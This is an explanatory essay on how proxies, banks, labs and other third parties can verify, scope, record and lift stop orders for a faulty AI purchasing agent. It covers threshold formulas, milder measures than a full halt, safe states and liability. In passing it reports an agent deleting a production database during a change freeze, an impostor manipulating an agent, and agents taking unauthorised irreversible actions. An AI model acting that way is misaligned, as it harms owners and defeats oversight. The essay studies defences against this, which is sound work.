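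The four hours should start when the agent can next act. Otherwise an order signed at 22:30 on Friday would lapse at 02:30 on Saturday, more than two days before the importer's server resumed and could read it. The bank would start its four hours as soon as it received the order, so the colleague would still need to find another proxy that night.

A weakly proven order should also do nothing except stop the agent. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* did lasting damage because the agent did more than shut down. Orders to delete data, move money or change the list of proxies should require full proof, even when they arrive in the same message as an order to stop.

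### What developers tell their models

A request to stop may also reach the AI model directly, for example if the agent reads an email from the supplier. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers parts of this situation. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should treat instructions from people it is not working for as information rather than orders. However, Claude should apply more scrutiny to requests that would loosen its behaviour than to requests to be more careful. If a request to stop really does come from Anthropic, Claude should comply, though it may say that it disagrees.

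These rules would probably let Claude pause the importer's purchases after reading the supplier's email and ask someone at the firm to confirm, but they would not require it to stop just because the supplier said so.

OpenAI took a similar approach in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and that it revised in October 2026. Instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs had no authority by default, and this included any email an agent opened with a mail tool. A model following this rule could treat the supplier's complaint as evidence that something had gone wrong, but not as a command.

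Neither approach lets a model recognise the colleague from the text of a message, and an impostor can copy her style as easily as her display name. The agent's program should therefore check her signature and authority, then pass the result to the model through a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

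## What must a third party know before it stops an agent it cannot see?

A genuine stop order from an authorised person can still be a mistake. On Friday night the importer's colleague can prove who she is and what she may do, but she can't see the agent, and her only evidence of a fault is a supplier's report of two identical orders. A short hold on payments needs very little evidence, because it does little harm if she is wrong. A complete halt needs much more, though not certainty, and she also needs some idea of what work it would leave unfinished.

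### Evidence and standing

Perez distinguishes what evidence justifies a stop from whose knowledge counts, which Perez calls "epistemic standing". A rule can get either one wrong. If the importer's bank listens only to its own customers, it ignores the supplier's two purchase orders until somebody at the importing firm repeats the complaint. If the bank acts on any report without asking for documents, a rival with a grudge has as much influence as the supplier.

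Almost all the AI laws and standards that Perez surveyed rely on what the regulated company knows. Yet banks, hospitals and airlines often see an AI system's mistakes before the company that runs the model does. The EU AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system covers only an organisation's own use, so an organisation that finds a problem has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

Older technologies settled these questions in different ways. Perez compares escalators, process plants and railways before turning to AI agents.

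### The escalator at Davis station

Perez calls the escalator's red button a simple stop, but it works only if somebody presses it. In February 2026, none of the riders at Davis station, near Boston, pressed it.

An escalator's steps had caught Steven McCluskey's shirt and tightened it around his throat. About twelve people walked past before somebody called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on without pressing the marked button beside them.

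Everyone who passed was allowed to stop the escalator, and nobody needed special knowledge to see that a man was in trouble. They may not have noticed the button, or may have assumed that pressing it was the staff's job. The transit authority later ran a campaign about the buttons. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that on 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and the person ahead pressed the button. The rider escaped with a hand injury. One rescue doesn't show that the campaign worked, especially since the helper was so close.

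Trained people also hesitate. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but a study Perez cites found that they did so in only about 3 percent of such approaches.

Naming the colleague as proxy therefore doesn't ensure that she will act. The owner could make her more likely to act by agreeing on a specific cue with her before leaving, such as "if a supplier reports duplicates and I don't answer, hold the payments". She would then have to recognise a situation instead of working out a policy late on a Friday night.

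### Process plants and railways

Stopping a refinery or chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. Material inside is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore decide the order of shutdown steps in advance. Instruments trigger the shutdown at set thresholds, and US law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators".

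This arrangement can leave out the worker who sees the problem first. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown. The operator in charge of the unit may order one. Similarly, the supplier could have the authority to recommend that the bank stop the agent.

Experts can also misread good evidence. At DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment, but operators blamed a familiar problem with condensation. A toxic release killed four workers. A bank clerk who sees harmless duplicate payments every week could likewise dismiss the importer's.

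On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so passengers, drivers and controllers share the decision. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. Stopping in the wrong place causes new problems. In September 2026, somebody pulled the emergency cord on a New York commuter train seconds before it reached its platform, and passengers climbed out, according to ABC7 New York's *Passenger in emotional distress sparks chaotic scene aboard Metro-North train* (2026).

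The person who raises an alarm also needs an answer. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but the passengers saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A bank that receives the supplier's complaint should tell the supplier what it is doing in response. Otherwise the supplier may take a more drastic step, such as cancelling every shipment to the importer.

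The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required a driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Once a supplier has reported a fault, the bank could likewise treat the importer's silence as a sign of danger.

### How sure is sure enough?

The colleague could mistakenly leave a faulty agent running or halt a sound one. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is doing harm, *H* the further harm expected before the owner regains control, *r* the share of that harm a stop would prevent, and *C* the loss from halting a sound agent.

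If the agent is faulty, stopping it saves *rH*. If it is sound, stopping it costs *C*. Stopping is better on average when

*prH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rH*).

With *H* = $50,000, *r* = 0.8 and *C* = $10,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20 percent. The colleague should therefore halt the agent if there is more than a 20 percent chance that it is unsound, even if it is probably sound.

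The threshold depends heavily on when the owner will be back, so the owner's arrival time is one of the most useful things a proxy can find out. If the owner lands on Saturday evening, they can deal with Monday's payments themselves, and *H* might fall to $5,000 of freight bookings made overnight. The threshold then rises to 71 percent.

### When people depend on the agent

Suppose instead that the agent schedules deliveries of oxygen to patients at home, and a wrongful halt could cost the equivalent of $500,000. If the suspected fault is still only duplicate orders, with *H* and *r* unchanged, the threshold rises to almost 93 percent. A proxy would make a serious mistake by halting this agent on the same evidence that justified halting the importer's agent.

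But the agent's fault may also threaten the patients. If it is sending oxygen to the wrong addresses and *H* is $5 million, the threshold falls to 11 percent. The proxy therefore has to know whether people are in more danger with the agent running or stopped, not just that they depend on it.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *rH* to *C*, so it avoids the discomfort of putting a dollar figure on a patient's life. If missing a fault would be four times as bad as halting a sound agent, the threshold is 20 percent.

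### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a cost only when the agent is sound. Some halts do damage whether or not it is faulty, as cutting the power to a refinery would. If the halt itself causes extra damage *D* in either case, the threshold becomes

(*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *rH*).

With *D* = $5,000, the importer's threshold rises from 20 to 30 percent. Once *D* reaches $40,000, the halt does as much damage as it would prevent, so no amount of evidence can justify it. The proxy would need a less damaging way to stop the agent.

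The formula also assumes that the agent must be stopped now or not at all. Spending an hour checking the importer's stock plan may be better than halting the agent immediately, especially while it is dormant. The formula also adds up everyone's losses, although the person deciding may bear only some of them. A bank that would have to pay for a wrongful halt but not for a missed fault will want stronger evidence than the formula requires.

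False alarms matter more when a company applies a stopping rule to many agents. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied false alarms with simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the robot's state at regular points, then replayed events from the same moment with different responses, 128,340 times in all. When the only response was to stop and start again, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at once was useful only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. Above that, the harm from unnecessary restarts outweighed the benefit of catching failures. One real monitor, set to a target false alarm rate of 5 percent, did worse than never intervening.

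Those percentages don't carry over to the importer, because a failed robot run mostly wastes time, whereas a faulty purchasing agent spends money. But the importer's results would also depend on which responses are available. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 included a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded if left to continue. When the researchers could also use a scripted recovery, the number rose to 34. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that an AI agent that is unlikely to finish a task may be just as unlikely to succeed after a restart, so an accurate warning can still lead to a bad decision.

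### Measures short of a halt

A proxy rarely has to choose between a full halt and doing nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of interventions from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating and finally terminating it, with thresholds proportionate to the severity of the problem. Four milder measures would be useful for an agent like the importer's:

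- **Pausing** stops work but keeps a record of where the agent was.
- **Freezing payments** leaves the agent free to do everything else.
- **Allowing reads only** lets it look things up but not change anything.
- **Refusing new tasks** lets it finish what it has begun.

Each measure helps only with certain faults. A payment freeze would not stop an agent from sending confidential prices to competitors, and neither would read-only access if the agent could still send messages. The controls also have to operate outside the agent. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Making the database itself read-only would have prevented the deletion.

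Anyone who pauses an agent should also consider how the pause will end. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a paused agent resumes when a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. The time limit keeps a mistaken pause from lasting indefinitely, but if it runs out over a weekend, a faulty agent could restart before anyone has looked at it.

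*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes an AI system that responds to cyberattacks and must prepare instructions for reversing every action it proposes. The system may take reversible steps on its own, such as cutting off a live session, but needs a person's permission for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. A proxy with little evidence could follow the same rule.

Milder options change the threshold for a full halt. The table uses invented but plausible values for the importer, with *H* still at $50,000.

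| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost if the agent is sound | Better than doing nothing | Better than the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments | 50% | $500 | Above 2% | – |
| Hold payments and refuse new orders | 70% | $2,000 | Above 5% | Above 13% |
| Halt everything | 80% | $10,000 | Above 20% | Above 62% |

The last column compares the extra harm each step prevents with its extra cost. A full halt prevents only $5,000 more harm than the middle measure but costs a sound business $8,000 more, so it is the best choice only when the agent is more likely than not to be faulty. The 20 percent threshold applies only if the colleague has no milder option.

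### What is a safe state?

A halted system is in a *safe state* if it does no further harm and somebody can restart it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state but does not define the term, and Perez found no definition in the other laws and standards either.

A system can look safe simply because it has stopped. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, and its one running locomotive caught fire. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, firefighters shut off the fuel and electrical breakers, in keeping with railway instructions. But that locomotive also supplied air to the brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. As the air leaked away,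 the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Before leaving, the firefighters had discussed the train's condition with two railway employees, a traffic controller and a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. The firefighters had put out the fire, but nobody there recognised what other function the engine was serving.

Something may also depend on a purchasing agent's work without outsiders knowing. Suppose the importer has a shipment of chilled food arriving on Saturday, and the agent has booked the ship but not the cold store. Halting all the agent's work would leave the food to spoil. Neither the supplier who reported the duplicates nor the bank would know about the shipment.

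This is harder when the agent works with several firms, because a step that is safe at one firm can cause harm at another. The bank might hold all the agent's payments, reasonably assuming they can wait. But if one of them is the freight firm's fee, the freight firm may refuse to release the food. A safe state for this agent therefore has to cover all its unfinished work together: the disputed payments stay on hold, the freight fee goes through, unconfirmed bookings stay unconfirmed, and a person arranges the cold store.

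No outsider could work that out on Friday night. The owner should list in advance the jobs the agent keeps going and who can take over each one, much as plant engineers plan a shutdown. *SENTINEL-RL* tests each proposed measure on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates web names into addresses. A company could simulate its own systems this way, but the importer would struggle to simulate those of its bank and freight firm.

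The timing of a halt also matters inside the agent's program. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, stops an agent at checkpoints between actions because a forced halt can leave shared data half-changed. But an agent stuck in the middle of an action never reaches the next checkpoint. A sensible compromise would be to wait a minute or so for a checkpoint, then force the halt if none comes.

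### What the supplier, the bank and the lab can see

None of the importer's counterparties can observe the sleeping agent directly, but each has part of the evidence.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Both orders, their numbers and times, and the importer's past orders | Whether the importer wants extra stock; orders to other suppliers |
| Bank | Waiting payments to every supplier and the usual pattern of spending | What each payment is for, beyond its reference; freight bookings |
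| Lab that runs the model | When the program last called the model and, if its privacy terms allow, what the model produced | Whether an order was sensible; what the program did with the model's output |

The bank can see whether the trouble extends to other suppliers. The lab might find that the model requested the order once but the supplier received it twice, which would point to a fault in the importer's program. But the lab knows the least about this customer's normal business.

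The colleague can combine what they know. Suppose the agent develops an ordering fault on one weekend in a hundred, a faulty agent sends this supplier duplicates half the time, and a sound agent deliberately repeats an order on 2 percent of weekends. Given the duplicates, the chance of a fault is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 20.2 percent.

By the figures in the previous table, that is enough to hold payments and refuse new orders, but not nearly enough for a full halt when milder measures are available.

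If the bank then finds a similar pair of payments to a second supplier, the chance rises to 86 percent, provided the two pairs are independent evidence. They may not be independent, because an importer stocking up before a price rise would repeat orders to several suppliers at once. The colleague should therefore check the firm's purchasing plan before relying on that figure.

She has time to do so. According to the gateway's reply to the supplier, the agent will wake at 06:00 on Monday, and the lab can confirm that the program has stopped calling its model. The freight firm's agent is still running, so she should immediately ask that firm to pause new bookings. She can then use Saturday to look for the owner's stock plan and ask about the chilled food. After that, she and the second person named in the grant can decide whether to halt everything.

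## Who answers for a stop that was wrong, late or incomplete?

The owner usually bears the loss first, because the agent trades in the owner's name. Contracts then determine how much of it the owner can pass on. Perez finds that AI laws requiring a way to stop a system leave open who is liable for a wrongful interruption, so courts would have to apply the ordinary rules on contract, negligence, defective products and computer misuse. Nobody can shift the blame to the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

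| Failure | Owner | Proxy | Recipient of the order | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound agent stopped | Liable to trading partners for contracts it then breaks | Liable to the owner if she exceeded her authority or was careless | Liable to the owner if it had neither a valid order nor a contractual right | Liable to its customer if its terms gave no ground for suspension |
| A harmful agent left running | Bound by the agent's orders; possibly negligent | Liable to the owner if she had agreed to act and ignored the report | Liable to the owner if it ignored a valid order | Possibly liable in negligence or for a defective product |
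| Only part of the work stopped | Bound by orders that others accepted in good faith | Liable to the owner if she carelessly left out a service she knew about | Possibly liable for a careless assurance that work had stopped | Rarely liable, since it controls only the model |
| A forged order obeyed | Likely to bear the loss if the recipient made every agreed check | Liable to the owner if she was careless with her key | Liable if it skipped the agreed checks | Possibly liable if weak security in its product let the forgery through |

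*Likely liabilities under general rules, which vary between countries.*

### When a sound agent is stopped

Suppose the importer meant to order twice because the supplier was about to raise its price. The colleague holds the payments, the supplier cancels the second order, and the importer later pays $8,000 more for the same goods. The colleague probably owes nothing, because agency law requires someone who acts for another person to stay within their authority and take reasonable care, but not to guarantee a good result. The colleague's position would be weaker if she had skipped the two calls her grant required.

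The bank is safe if its agreement with the importer lets it act on her order, but it may be in breach if it held the payments on the supplier's word alone. A lab that suspended the importer's account without grounds in its terms would also be in breach, although business terms often cap what a provider owes.

Other people who lose money may have no claim, because negligence law in many countries gives little compensation for purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the damaged metal and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on batches it could not make during the power cut. By the same reasoning, if a careless halt let a shipment of chilled food spoil, the food's owner might recover its value, but a restaurant that closed because the food never arrived probably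 could not recover its lost sales.

### When a harmful agent is left running

The common law rarely holds people liable for failing to prevent harm they did not cause. The main exceptions are people who have taken on the job of preventing the harm and people who control the source of the danger.

The owner controls the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable, even when nobody could predict what a particular agent would do. A responsible director could not deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. On this argument, an owner who boards a long flight without naming a proxy may be negligent. A director might also be responsible for agents that staff use without approval, because directors must take reasonable steps to find out what their company is doing.

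Some lawyers would go further and make owners pay without proof of carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as an open question and warns that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot manage or insure the risk.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could clarify what precautions a model provider owes the public, but it may offer little guidance on a lab's responsibility when its customer wrote a faulty purchasing program.

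The colleague could be liable to the owner if she agreed to act as proxy and then ignored the supplier's call. But she could also become a "liability sponge", a term Perez cites for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they did not really control. To prevent this, her grant should state when she must be reachable and require her only to consider a report and decide on it with reasonable care.

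### When the stop reaches only part of the work

A stop can miss something even when nobody was careless. If the agent opened an account with a new supplier on Thursday and nobody knew, the importer still owes money for orders the supplier accepted in good faith.

Careless assurances are riskier. Suppose the freight firm tells the importer that all work has stopped, without having heard from the second carrier. The importer does not phone the carrier and misses the deadline for free cancellation. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), Britain's highest court accepted that a careless statement can create liability for financial loss if the speaker has taken responsibility for its accuracy. The bank in that case was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. The freight firm would be safer reporting that it had stopped new bookings but did not know the status of one request.

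Contracts could set a deadline for each company to act on a stop order and report back. The EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on technical access and assistance. Perez points out that this requirement covers compliance with the Act, not what the companies owe one another when the system has to stop.

### When someone obeys a forged order

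Anyone who forges a stop command is liable. US computer-crime law makes it an offence to damage a computer through unauthorised commands. Victims can sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, but this is of little use if nobody can find the forger.

American banking law divides such losses between innocent parties in a sensible way. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a procedure for checking payment orders and cancellations. A cancellation that fails the check has no effect unless the bank agrees to it. If a forged payment order passes a commercially reasonable check and the bank acts in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss.

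Contracts could treat stop orders the same way. The importer would bear the loss if a thief used the colleague's key and the order passed every check, but the bank would bear it if it acted on an unsigned email. An agent that obeys anyone who copies its owner's display name makes no real check, so the injured party might have a claim against the company that built the agent.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

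Some of these claims will become easier from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) revises 1985 rules that make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without fault. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the revision extends the rules to AI and other software and adds compensation for psychological harm.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm update, explains that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, following a correction to the original text. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Companies update agents often, so courts will probably have to decide which updates count as substantial.

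Liability for security flaws is most relevant when a stop order is forged. Reed Smith notes that a failure to meet cybersecurity requirements or supply security updates can make a product defective, and that a company cannot exclude this liability by contract. The manufacturer is also fully liable to the victim when a defect and a criminal's act together cause the harm.

The directive would not help the importer, even if what happened that weekend had come after the start date. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A patient who became ill because an impostor had halted an oxygen-delivery agent would have a much better case. The patient would normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court could order the company to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, could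 presume some of these points. The patient could also bring other claims under national law, such as breach of contract.

Countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June that many had been slow to do so. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old law for a while.

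### Should proxies have legal protection?

Many American states protect people who give emergency help from claims for ordinary carelessness, though usually not for gross negligence. German law similarly protects someone who manages another person's affairs to avert an imminent danger. These rules could protect some proxies, but nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind.

The case for protection is that a proxy may face more blame for a mistaken stop than for doing nothing. On the earlier figures for a full halt, a wrongful one costs the importer $10,000 and a justified one saves $40,000, so with no milder option, halting serves the importer above a 20 percent chance of a fault. Now suppose the colleague expects to pay a tenth of the loss from a wrongful halt, but only a hundredth of the loss if she wrongly does nothing. With *p* as the chance of a fault, halting is better for her personally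 when

0.01 × 40,000 × *p* > 0.1 × 10,000 × (1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 71 percent. Between 20 and 71 percent, halting is better for the importer and worse for her.

The same formula supports the objection that protection encourages careless stops. If the law protected her completely when she stopped the agent and not at all when she left it running, she would benefit from halting it on the slightest suspicion. Protecting her against claims for both kinds of honest mistake would remove that bias and let her concentrate on the importer's interests, although it would also give her less reason to be careful.

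A proxy should therefore be protected only if she has an honest reason, makes the checks in her grant, chooses the mildest measure that would work and tells the owner promptly. Protection should not cover gross negligence or a competitor who wants to disrupt a rival. Railways give anyone access to an alarm but punish misuse. London's byelaws, for example, forbid using one "without reasonable cause". Misuse continues despite the penalties. Greater Anglia, a British train company, recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delays. Unlike an escalator button, a signed stop order at least identifies the person responsible.

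Employees need protection from their employer as well as from lawsuits. Perez notes that California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger. A similar rule could protect an employee who stops one of the firm's own agents in good faith. Anyone harmed by an honest mistake should still be able to claim compensation, usually from the owner, who chose to use an agent and can insure it.

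### Should anyone have a duty to stop an agent?

France and Germany can punish a person who could safely have helped someone in danger but did not. Common-law countries mostly impose no such duty on strangers. Even the French and German laws concern emergencies such as accidents, so they would not require a bank to prevent an importer from buying too much stock.

A broad duty for everyone able to stop an agent would cause problems too. The importer's bank, lab and freight firm would all have to act on the supplier's report, and each might order a full halt to avoid being sued, or assume that another would deal with it. The lab would also need to look into far more of its customers' business than most of them would accept.

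Perez proposes a narrower duty, under which companies that control part of an agentic system would have to maintain a mechanism for stopping it and use that mechanism when ordered. A cloud host would then not have to judge a customer's purchases. But the duty would do little when nobody with authority was available to give the order.

A duty to answer reports would help fill that gap. If the supplier sent the bank two identical purchase orders, the bank would have to examine them, try the importer's listed contacts and reply within a few hours. Perez suggests a similar duty for public authorities, which would have to evaluate credible evidence from an organisation using a risky system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A stronger duty makes sense when someone's life is at risk, because waiting for the owner could do harm that money cannot repair.

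### What the record must contain

A reviewer needs to know what the proxy knew when she acted, which is hard to reconstruct once the outcome is known. The decision record in Sato's escalation draft is a useful model. Anyone who terminates an agent's session must give the type of reason, an explanation and the safety concern behind the decision, and can add a reference such as an incident number. The component that supervises the agent rejects a termination if the safety concern is missing. It does not check whether the reasons are sound, and nobody can edit them afterwards.

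A separate log shows when the component notified each person, whether the message arrived and who did not answer. It also lists the decisions the component refused, so a reviewer can tell whether a second order never arrived or was refused. Sato warns that a person's signature covers the number of the request they answered but not the details of the action, so a reviewer must also check the original request, which has its own signature.

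The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve technical evidence. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation). The importer could not save the lab's weights, but it could record which model version its agent used and ask the lab to keep that weekend's logs.

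As evidence that the work has stopped, the importer could keep the signed reports that Zhu and Wang require from each service. Each report identifies the withdrawn grant, the part of the system it covers, where the fence falls in the service's log, what remains open, and which messages the service sent to or received from others. Zhu and Wang also discuss Bounded Agent Closure, another proposal for auditing shutdowns, which checks evidence about an agent's authority, execution, commitments and operating state against a specification. It doesn't stop anything itself, so it complements their protocol.

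For the importer, a single file could hold the following.

| Item | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Order | The colleague's signed order, number 7c1e-40b2, from 22:30 on Friday |
| Grant | The owner's signed grant to her and register entry 418 |
| Evidence | Both purchase orders, the supplier's message, her call log and her reasons |
| Response times | Gateway stored the order at 22:31; bank held payments at 22:40; freight firm paused bookings at 22:55; server applied the order at 06:00 on Monday |
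| Technical evidence | The program's logs, its settings and the version of the model it called |
| Undetermined | One booking request to the second carrier |

The file should be kept where the agent cannot reach it, because an agent that can alter the file may do so before anyone stops it. Perez makes this point about essential records generally.

### Notice and a way to object

The colleague cannot know which of the owner's devices will reconnect first, so she should send notice by phone message and email and leave a copy at the office. In it, she should explain what she stopped and why, what remains uncertain and how the owner can object. She should also tell everyone affected when the stop ends. Sato's draft has a similar rule for lapsed requests, which keeps people from spending time on decisions that are no longer needed.

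The importer's owner can lift a stop imposed by their own colleague, so they need a way to appeal only when the bank, the lab or a public authority imposed it. The furniture maker that shares a container with the importer should also be able to object if the stop strands its goods. Someone who did not make the original decision should review any appeal or objection.

The rules also have to cover a reviewer who misses the deadline. In that case, the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the government's order in force. That is defensible for a dangerous model, but a bank should not be able to extend a hold on a customer's money by ignoring the complaint, so a short hold on ordinary payments should lapse if the bank misses its deadline. If the stop protects patients, the case should pass to a second reviewer and the stop should continue until somebody has examined it.

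### Lifting the stop

Perez finds that no AI law specifies who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has a better-developed procedure. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again only after setting out the corrective work each aircraft needed "before further flight". The aircraft's return depended on evidence that the danger had gone. The original grounding order set no date for that return and did not require investigators to finish their work on the accidents first.

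The importer could do the same on a smaller scale. Before the agent restarts, someone should identify the fault, test the repair on Friday's messages and compare the agent's orders with the suppliers' records. The owner and a second authorised person could then sign a resume order that names the repaired program, its new grant and any temporary limits. Under Sato's draft, a suspension also lasts until people resolve it by hand.

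If the owner and the colleague disagree, the owner should normally prevail, because the agent is theirs and the colleague's authority ended when the owner was back in contact. But the owner should read her evidence first, and the record should include her objection if they overrule her. If the agent then does more damage, the record will show who chose to restart it. The owner cannot lift a regulator's order or a hold the bank may impose under its own contract.

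The colleague should also be suspicious of a message from a returning owner, because an impostor would send much the same one. A text from an airport is not enough reason to release the payments. The owner needs to prove their identity as fully as for any other restart.

When an agent wakes late, its queue may still contain instructions from before the stop, and a task that was sensible on Friday may be pointless on Monday. Sato gives the example of an agent whose permission is still valid after its mission has ended. If a mission ends while a request for a human decision is open, the supervising component terminates the session.

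The importer should therefore issue version 8 of the grant without carrying over any work from version 7. A person would review the old tasks and reapprove only those the firm still wants, at current prices and quantities. If a forgotten backup copy of the program starts running a month later with version 7, the bank's fence will refuse its payments.

### Monday morning at the importer

The server wakes at 06:00 with purchasing suspended, so the third set of orders never goes out. At 07:30 the register of proxies comes back online and confirms that the colleague still had authority on Friday.

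The owner lands at 08:10, proves their identity to the bank and calls the colleague. They have less than an hour before the payment run. The bank is holding four payments, two to the supplier that reported the duplicates and two to another supplier. The owner says they meant to order twice from the second supplier because its prices were about to rise. The colleague is not convinced and opens the stock plan, which shows two orders for the second supplier and one for the first.

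At 08:40 the owner and the second person named in the grant release three payments and ask the bank to cancel the fourth. The bank sends the three on schedule at 09:00. The colleague was wrong about the second supplier, but her hold delayed nothing and cost nobody money.

The second carrier replies at 10:15. Its old system confirmed the booking on Saturday, and cancelling it will cost $600. The importer pays, because its agent made the request before the stop and the freight firm passed on the cancellation as soon as it heard. The colleague told the freight firm everything she knew on Friday, so she owes nothing.

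In the afternoon a technician finds that the program resent an order whenever a supplier took more than a minute to confirm it. The owner retires version 7 while the technician repairs the program and tests it on Friday's messages. On Tuesday the agent restarts under version 8, with a daily spending limit of $2,000 and an empty queue.
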